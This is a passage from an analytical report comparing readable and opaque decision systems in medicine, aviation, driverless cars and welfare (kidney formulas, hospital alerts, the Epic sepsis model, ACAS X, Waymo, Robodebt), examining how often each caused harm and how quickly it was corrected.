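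Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, checked this against direct measurements in 311 Black adults with kidney disease. Among those with a measured GFR of 20 to 25, just above the cut-off, the formula overestimated GFR by an average of 5.1 points with the race factor and 1.3 without it. Among 1,616 Black patients, the median time from joining the study to an estimated GFR below 20 was 13.9 years with the factor and 12.0 years without it.

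The race factor in kidney function equations was visible to people who read the laboratory reports. A kidney specialist interviewed in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* recalls that reports before 2021 typically listed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

A 2021 formula leaves out race and adjusts the other numbers. The version in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives both women an estimate of 19, so both would qualify. When the formula's developers tested it on new patients, its estimates were too low by a median of 3.6 points for Black people and too high by a median of 3.9 for others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate, but Frazier and colleagues note that the test would first have to become cheaper and more widely available.

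The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, has required race-neutral estimates of kidney function since July 2022. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a policy that took effect in January 2023 also required hospitals to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed. In a study reported by HCPLive, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 candidates had regained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years each. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates.

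These figures leave out people who died before the correction or never reached the waiting list. Some who did reach it couldn't prove they qualified. At one transplant centre, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction. Of these, 109 received one and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

The kidney formula counts against the idea that readable systems get corrected quickly, since race factors of this kind lasted more than twenty years. But once OPTN decided to act, a readable formula made the remedy much easier. A hospital with an old blood test could redo the calculation and find the date the patient should have qualified. With a complex model, it would have needed the version in use at the time and a record of every input.

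### Hospital alerts that failed

Electronic health records contain many simple if-then rules that remind doctors to order a test or warn them about a drug. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures of such rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used alert counts from before and after each failure to estimate how many alerts should have appeared during it, allowing for weekends and growth over time.

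| Alert | Cause of the failure | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by mistake | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
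| Heart patients not taking a drug to prevent clots | A separate drug database stopped listing any such drugs | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |
| All reminders | A software upgrade disturbed the code that processed them | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |

One alert can appear many times for the same patient, so the number of patients affected was much smaller than these figures. The researchers did not measure how many people became ill as a result.

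Users complained almost at once about the extra alerts, one of which recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. The failures that stopped alerts from appearing lasted for years because few people notice a missing reminder. One of the researchers discovered the thyroid alert's failure by chance while demonstrating the software. The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared and immediately saw the gap in alerts for lead tests.

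Anyone who opened the lead-test rule could have seen that it checked toddlers' smoking status. But the hospital's log of changes had no entry for the edit, and a second, automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained. A readable rule offers little protection if people rely on their memory of it instead of reading the version that is running.

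Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one such malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Most had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six had found any by reviewing reports of how their alerts performed. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The survey can't establish how common the problem is nationally, because it went to a professional mailing list and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer.

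A rule can also go wrong without anyone editing it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert for smokers who were not receiving a drug to help them quit. The rule checked a list of ingredients that included varenicline, which was then sold only as a pill for smokers. In 2021 regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The list automatically included the new product, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers checked the list after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

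Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, tried a more orderly search for malfunctioning alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. They took about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, ranked them by how often staff overrode them, and plotted the changes over six months. They then showed the worst alerts to a panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode these about 95% of the time.

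One of the eleven alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with staff suggested two likely causes. The hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert interrupted bedside nurses, who thought that monitoring infection control was not their job. The team recommended showing it only to infection-control staff.

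The formula was correct, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The Mayo method finds alerts that annoy people, so it would probably have missed the Boston thyroid alert, which fired less and less often as patients with the old drug code stopped taking the drug. The study also didn't test whether patients fared better after the review.

### A risk score that predicted cost

Proprietary models have done harm in some of the same ways. Many American hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one of these scores at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its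 programme.

Although the score did not use race, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

The fault lay in the score's target, which was the cost of a patient's care. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs each year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same predicted cost.

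To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping the healthiest white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows the size of the gap, but not what a better model would achieve, because a real model can't predict illness perfectly. In a separate test, they trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second.

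The researchers were outsiders who found the fault by comparing the score's inputs and outputs with what later happened to patients. They did not need to read the formula, which might even have reassured people because it had no race factor like the one in the kidney formula. They needed to know that the target was cost and to have health records linked to each score, which a vendor or hospital can easily refuse to share. When they contacted the manufacturer, it confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with them on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

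Publishing the score would not have removed the bias, so the case supports the correction claim only to the extent that secrecy kept other researchers from running the same check sooner.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, which makes the medical records software used in many American hospitals, supplied a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

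In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranked patients by risk, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

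At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, about two-thirds of all cases, and about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms. Only 183 of the patients whose sepsis it caught had not already received prompt antibiotics, and these were the patients an early warning could have helped most.

Epic objected that a hospital should tune the model before using it. Changing the threshold would have altered the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Differing definitions of sepsis are a more plausible source of the disagreement. Epic had relied partly on billing codes and on when doctors began treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

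Another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, tested how the model's accuracy depended on timing in a 2024 study of about 77,000 hospital stays. Across predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when the team counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they ordered, so it could look accurate in records and still warn too late to be useful.

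Epic released a revised version in 2022 that relies less on orders for antibiotics, and it recommends that hospitals train this version on their own patients. The Michigan figures describe the original model, so a hospital can't use them to judge how well the revised one would work there.

Wong and colleagues describe the original model as a form of logistic regression. An expert with the weights could have worked through it, so this was a case of secrecy more than of technical opacity. If the model had been published, outsiders could have seen that it depended on doctors' own orders, a fault that someone reading the list of variables might well have challenged. But even with the published weights, finding the model's AUC in Michigan would have required comparing its scores with what happened to patients.

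### nH Predict

nH Predict is hard to assess because the system is secret and the only public evidence about it comes from a dispute. The tool, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the estimates to override doctors and cut off payment for care that older patients still needed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to what care a patient may need.

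The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The first figure doesn't establish the tool's error rate, although many news reports described it as a 90% error rate. If an insurer issued 10,000 denials and 0.2% of the patients appealed, there would be 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials could include thousands of mistakes or very few. The low appeal rate would also let a faulty system continue for a long time at little cost to the insurer.

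In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the other two go ahead as contract claims, based on the company's promise that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true. The case has so far provided no measured rate of harm, so it can't be counted for or against the frequency claim.

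### Mammography screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence in favour of an opaque medical system comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening with a deep-learning system. The system sorted mammograms by risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read them, and marked suspicious areas.

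The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. The result doesn't establish that AI prevented any interval cancers, because a ratio of 1 is well inside the confidence interval.

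The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Together with the interval cancer rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it:

cancers found = interval cancers × sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)

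1.55 × 0.805 / 0.195 ≈ 6.4 and 1.76 × 0.738 / 0.262 ≈ 5.0

Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers rather than from fewer appearing later. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to ever cause trouble, and finding those would have led to unnecessary treatment. But such cancers are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell whether fewer women will die.

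The trial is good evidence against the broad frequency claim, because adding an opaque system did not increase errors. It did not compare that system with an interpretable one, because the realistic alternative was a second radiologist.

### Differences other than opacity

The Swedish system had a target close to what patients care about. Doctors can confirm by biopsy whether a woman has breast cancer, and access to care affects her diagnosis much less than it affects her medical bills. The commercial risk score had a poor target, and the sepsis model had a target tied to what doctors were already doing. Bad targets can't explain every failure. The kidney formula estimated the right quantity but adjusted it badly. Three of the four Boston failures began when something around a sound rule changed, and the fourth began when somebody edited the rule, apparently by mistake.

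The systems also differed in whether testing came before adoption. The Swedish researchers compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening in the clinics where radiologists would use it, and counted the errors of both. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the Epic sepsis model before Wong and colleagues published their test, and doctors had used the kidney formula for a decade before Zelnick and colleagues measured how it delayed transplants. A hospital can test either kind of system silently for a few months by recording its outputs without showing them to staff, then comparing them with patients' outcomes. This costs far less than a randomised trial and would probably have exposed the sepsis model's weakness.

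In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested the radiologist and the software together. But a clinician's presence is not much of a safeguard by itself. Doctors followed the kidney cut-off even though they could see both results on the laboratory report, and Mayo staff overrode the most frequent alerts almost automatically. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models made clinicians less accurate, and most of that loss remained when the clinicians saw explanations.

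The people who ran these systems also had different reasons to look for mistakes. Those who run a screening programme usually learn of the cancers it misses, and Swedish researchers could count such cases in both groups. An insurer that wrongly ends payment for a nursing home saves money unless the patient appeals. Cofone and Strandburg's argument about secrecy applies most strongly to decisions like the insurer's, because the system's owner can gain from an error that outsiders can't see.

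These cases are not a fair sample of medical systems. Researchers investigated the kidney formula and the risk score because they suspected a problem, while a trial as large as MASAI usually goes to a product that has already done well in smaller studies. MASAI's result doesn't show that other opaque products are reliable, and manufacturers have had to recall some of them. The result also applies only to the system as it was during the trial. The thyroid alert in Boston worked until somebody changed a drug code, and a clinic that changes its equipment or software would have to keep counting interval cancers to know whether the Swedish result still holds there.

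## Safety records in aviation and driverless cars

The Swedish mammography trial had no readable system for comparison. Aviation comes closer to a like-for-like test because researchers have run two collision-avoidance systems through the same simulated encounters. Both systems warn airliner pilots of an impending collision and advise them to climb or descend. Engineers wrote the older one, TCAS II, as a set of rules, while a computer calculated the advice in the newer one, ACAS X.

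### Rules written by hand

TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos describe how it works in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). The system projects both aircraft's paths forward in a straight line to estimate how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, for example, would be closest in 30 seconds. If the time and the distance are both small, the system calculates how much separation a climb and a descent would each give, allowing the pilot five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough. If both aircraft have the system, they exchange messages so that they don't both move in the same direction.

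The full logic of TCAS II is much messier than this outline. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that engineers built it by hand over many years and that it contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". An attempt to correct one part had unexpected effects on others. An engineer can read each rule but can't easily predict what the rules will do together, so TCAS II is far from being a formula that someone could work through by hand.

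Readable rules also did not lead to quick corrections. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the other crew descended as TCAS had advised. Reversing the second crew's advice would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that this kind of flaw and one other would cause a collision every 9.5 years, more than seven times the tolerable rate. Europe did not require a corrected version, 7.1, until 2015.

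### A table computed by optimisation

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers. Its designers described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results are partly random. Each state is a possible situation, such as the other aircraft flying level, 200 feet above and 20 seconds away, and there may be as many as 10 million states. The actions are the pieces of advice the system can give, including no advice. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every state that could come next, and these probabilities account for pilots who react late.

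The designers also assign a penalty to each result. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. There is a small penalty for giving advice, because unnecessary alerts disrupt flights, and further penalties for reversing the advice or demanding a steeper climb.

A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected cost in every state. It starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time, a method called dynamic programming. At each step it calculates

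V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. Just before a possible collision, the risk is 5% if the system stays silent and 0.5% if it advises a climb. The expected penalty is 0.05 for silence and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 for advising a climb, so advising a climb is better. In an earlier state, the two aircraft are at almost the same height, with an 80% chance of drifting safely apart and a 20% chance of reaching the dangerous state. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.003, and an immediate alert has one of at least 0.01, so it is better to wait. A simplified version of ACAS X delayed alerts in this way, which surprised many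 people who had worked on TCAS for years.

In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and its results filled about 300 megabytes. Every second in flight, the system estimates how likely each state is, looks up the penalties and chooses the action with the lowest average penalty.

An expert can read the objective and argue that it should penalize unnecessary alerts more heavily, or notice that the model omits something. In early simulations, for example, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the designers had not included such approaches in the model. The entries in the table are harder to interpret, because each is a single number that the computer calculated by averaging over a vast number of possible futures. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand such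 logic directly, so the safety community would need confidence in the method that produced it.

### Checking entries that nobody can explain

Engineers can still test whether an entry is safe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) took each kind of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and worked out every path an aircraft could follow while obeying it. They then defined a safe region, which contains all the positions of the other aircraft from which none of these paths leads to a near mid-air collision. They verified their formulas for these regions with theorem-proving software and compared the regions with a 2014 version of the table.

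In 44,306 (about 1%) of the 4,461,600 head-on situations checked, the table's first advice did not meet the conditions for safety. The aircraft were already too close for any advice to work in 11,524 of these cases, but different advice would have been safe in the other 32,782.

In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and another, 20 seconds away and 600 feet higher, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot reacts, the first aircraft passes about 560 feet above the second. The table's advice to the first pilot is not to climb, but levelling off would take the aircraft only about 30 feet below the other.

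Some of these failures may not have been dangerous, because Jeannin and colleagues checked only the first advice from one component, and the system can strengthen or reverse its advice later. Their proofs also assume that the other aircraft holds a steady course. But the developers received the results while they were still revising the system, and had already found some of the same problems through simulation. The method works because a few numbers describe an encounter and geometry defines the harm, so it cannot be used in the same way to define a safe region for a mammogram.

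### Simulated results and early service

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) reports that ACAS X reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by 59% and unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25%, compared with TCAS II. These figures come from simulated encounters, and the laboratory developed the system itself.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, later ran its own simulations of European traffic, with encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) gives a smaller safety benefit over TCAS II for ACAS Xa, the airliner version. The benefit was 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advice and about 47% when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories. TCAS II did better in some situations, including encounters between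 5,000 and 13,500 feet in which both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

How much TCAS II reduces collision risk depends heavily on how pilots respond. In simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the system cut the risk of a near mid-air collision to 1.59% of what it would be without the system if both pilots responded, but only to 9.61% if one did not. Pilots often respond incorrectly in practice. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings from European airspace, and *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in another 34% of cases. EUROCONTROL's figure of 47% may therefore be closer to real conditions, although its simulated pilot only ignored the advice rather than flying the wrong way.

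There is still little operational evidence on ACAS Xa. European law has allowed airliners to carry it instead of TCAS II since 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. Bianco reports in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that airlines are already using it, but gives no collision or alert rates. Collision rates will take a long time to measure. If the old rate were one collision every 9.5 years, about 28 years would have to pass without one before chance became an unlikely explanation. Unnecessary alerts and near misses are common enough to measure much sooner, and EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the system in service.

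One current safety review concerns a part of ACAS Xa that anyone can read. The system does not advise pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground, below cut-off heights that people chose. NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* reports that a standards committee set up a team to review low-altitude alerts after an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington on 29 January 2025. For that team, Rorie and Sadler (2026) asked 12 pilots about lowering the cut-off from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure.

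The comparison counts against the frequency claim, because the less readable system did better overall in both sets of simulations. It doesn't show that opacity helped. The designers of ACAS X had decades of experience with TCAS and far more computing power, and a team that rewrote TCAS's rules from scratch with the same resources might have closed some of the gap.

### Waymo's crash record

Nobody has written a short, readable set of rules that can drive a car through a city, so the realistic alternative to a driverless car is a human driver. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software is technically opaque because it relies heavily on neural networks, and most of it is also secret.

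Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
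| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance at the benchmark rate. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the 88 include some in which another driver hit its car from behind.

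### How the human benchmark works

The benchmark starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city tend to have more crashes per mile.

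The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, each has crashed once in 100 miles, but there has been only one crash in 200 miles of driving. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with the second figure would make its cars look worse than they are.

Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the injury benchmark to account for them. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such adjustment, so underreporting can't have inflated Waymo's advantage on those measures.

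The comparison between Waymo and human drivers does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. This average is a reasonable baseline for measuring the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

Serious crashes are rare enough for luck to matter. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate over the same distance. Three crashes are consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

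Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not publish a separate rate for them because it has not driven far enough. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, for example, we would expect them to have about 2.7 in 271.3 million miles. A company that was no safer than human drivers would have about a 7% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

### Insurance claims and outside criticism

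Insurance claims offer a check independent of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. But the study covered only about 25 million miles, and Waymo worked on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

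Quartz reports several criticisms of Waymo's safety data. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, the number of severe crashes is small, and much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Researchers can partly address the last criticism by downloading the crash list and mileage and repeating the calculation. They can't use the data to judge how the cars would do on unmapped roads. Waymo's safety record also doesn't apply to other companies' vehicles, such as the Uber and Cruise cars that hit pedestrians.

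### School buses and a repair that may not have worked

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to do so. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely.

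Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on before its lights had turned off or its stop arm had folded. The company had already updated the software, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Cameras on buses in Austin continued to record violations after the recall, and Education Week (2026) put the total at 23 by late January. The National Transportation Safety Board then opened its own inquiry.

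In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Both statements could be true if a later update solved the problem.

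This gives the correction claim some support. An engineer could check a written rule such as "stay stopped until the arm folds" by reading it, whereas a repair to a learned system has to be tested, and the tests may miss something. But the recall report also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles. The fault may have come from that design choice, which people outside the company could have questioned if they had known about it.

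According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the recall filing reported no collisions. A car could therefore pass many buses illegally without affecting Waymo's crash rates, and outcome validation would miss these violations unless somebody counted them.

### Crash reports and known mileage

Researchers can measure Waymo's crash rates largely because companies that operate driverless cars have to report their crashes. A federal order covers every crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury, as well as many minor crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation.

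Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how many miles the cars drove. Ten crashes in one million miles would be alarming, but ten in 100 million might be excellent. Outside researchers depend on the mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but it uses no mileage data. It can therefore compare the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, but not their crash rates.

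Both fields also define harm by events that people can detect without looking inside the system, such as an airbag deploying or two aircraft coming close enough on radar to count as a near mid-air collision. The courts that used COMPAS had no measure this clear, because a new arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime.

The school-bus violations are clearly defined, but to turn Austin's 23 incidents into a rate, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met there. To compare that rate with human driving, they would also need to know how often people passed buses in the same situation.

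## What official investigations found when systems failed

A crash rate measures only how often a system does harm. Inquiries, audits and accident reports better explain how the harm came about, because investigators can demand internal documents and question the people who built the system. For each of eight well-known failures, we can ask what the system computed and who could see how, which step caused the harm, how many people were hurt, and how long correction took. We can also ask whether seeing the model would have prevented the harm.

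These cases can't settle the frequency claim, because official inquiries examine systems that failed and don't show how many similar systems run without trouble. But a single well-documented case can show whether somebody could have read the step that hurt people.

### Robodebt's averaging

Australian unemployment benefit depends on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported totals to the tax office, often for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt compared the two. The system divided the annual total equally among the year's 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income a person had reported for a fortnight on benefit, the department asked for evidence of their actual earnings. If they couldn't supply it, the department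 demanded money back.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then spends the other 13 on benefit and correctly reports no income. Averaging gives A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the supposed overpayment is

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

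and the person in fact owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose earnings are steady. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) reports that the department knew this was true of only 2% to 6% of people on the two main payments. Peter Whiteford, an expert on social security, later analysed official data and found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls warning about averaging in 2017 and thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

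The people who received the debts had little chance of working this out. Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on their cases in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. A casual security guard confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, not realising that the system would then spread it across the year. The system calculated a debt of A$3,777.43, which fell to zero once he supplied more detail. A woman had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there all year. Her debt of A$5,874.53 also fell to zero. Another woman had payslips and a diary of her hours but couldn't find out how to enter them.

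Clarke and colleagues describe Robodebt as a warning against "opaque inferencing processes", although the calculation only divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. The method was opaque to recipients, because their letters did not explain the averaging, but officials understood it.

Some of those officials had also been told that it was probably unlawful. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the royal commission's account. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission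 found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing this proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017. It cleared the other four people the royal commission had referred to it.

The Ombudsman's investigation suggests that disclosure to an expert is not enough. Glenn examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it raised them. He noted that about 20% of the people whom the department contacted about a discrepancy explained it and turned out to owe nothing, much the same as under the old manual process. But that figure could not include mistakes about people who never replied, whose income the system was most likely to average. The department had not modelled how many debts would be too high. Glenn suggested that it test a sizeable sample, and this kind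 of outcome validation would have revealed more than the rules did.

Automation made the harm much larger. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, choosing the most suspicious, and could require employers to supply records. Under the new system, the department expected to make 783,000 interventions in a year and left recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. Some of the debts went back six or seven years, but the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two.

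Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal had ruled against the government in ten cases by March 2017, according to Clarke and colleagues, but the department ignored these decisions and avoided test cases in the Federal Court. The department stopped raising debts based on averaging alone only in November 2019, shortly after the government's chief legal adviser found fault with the practice.

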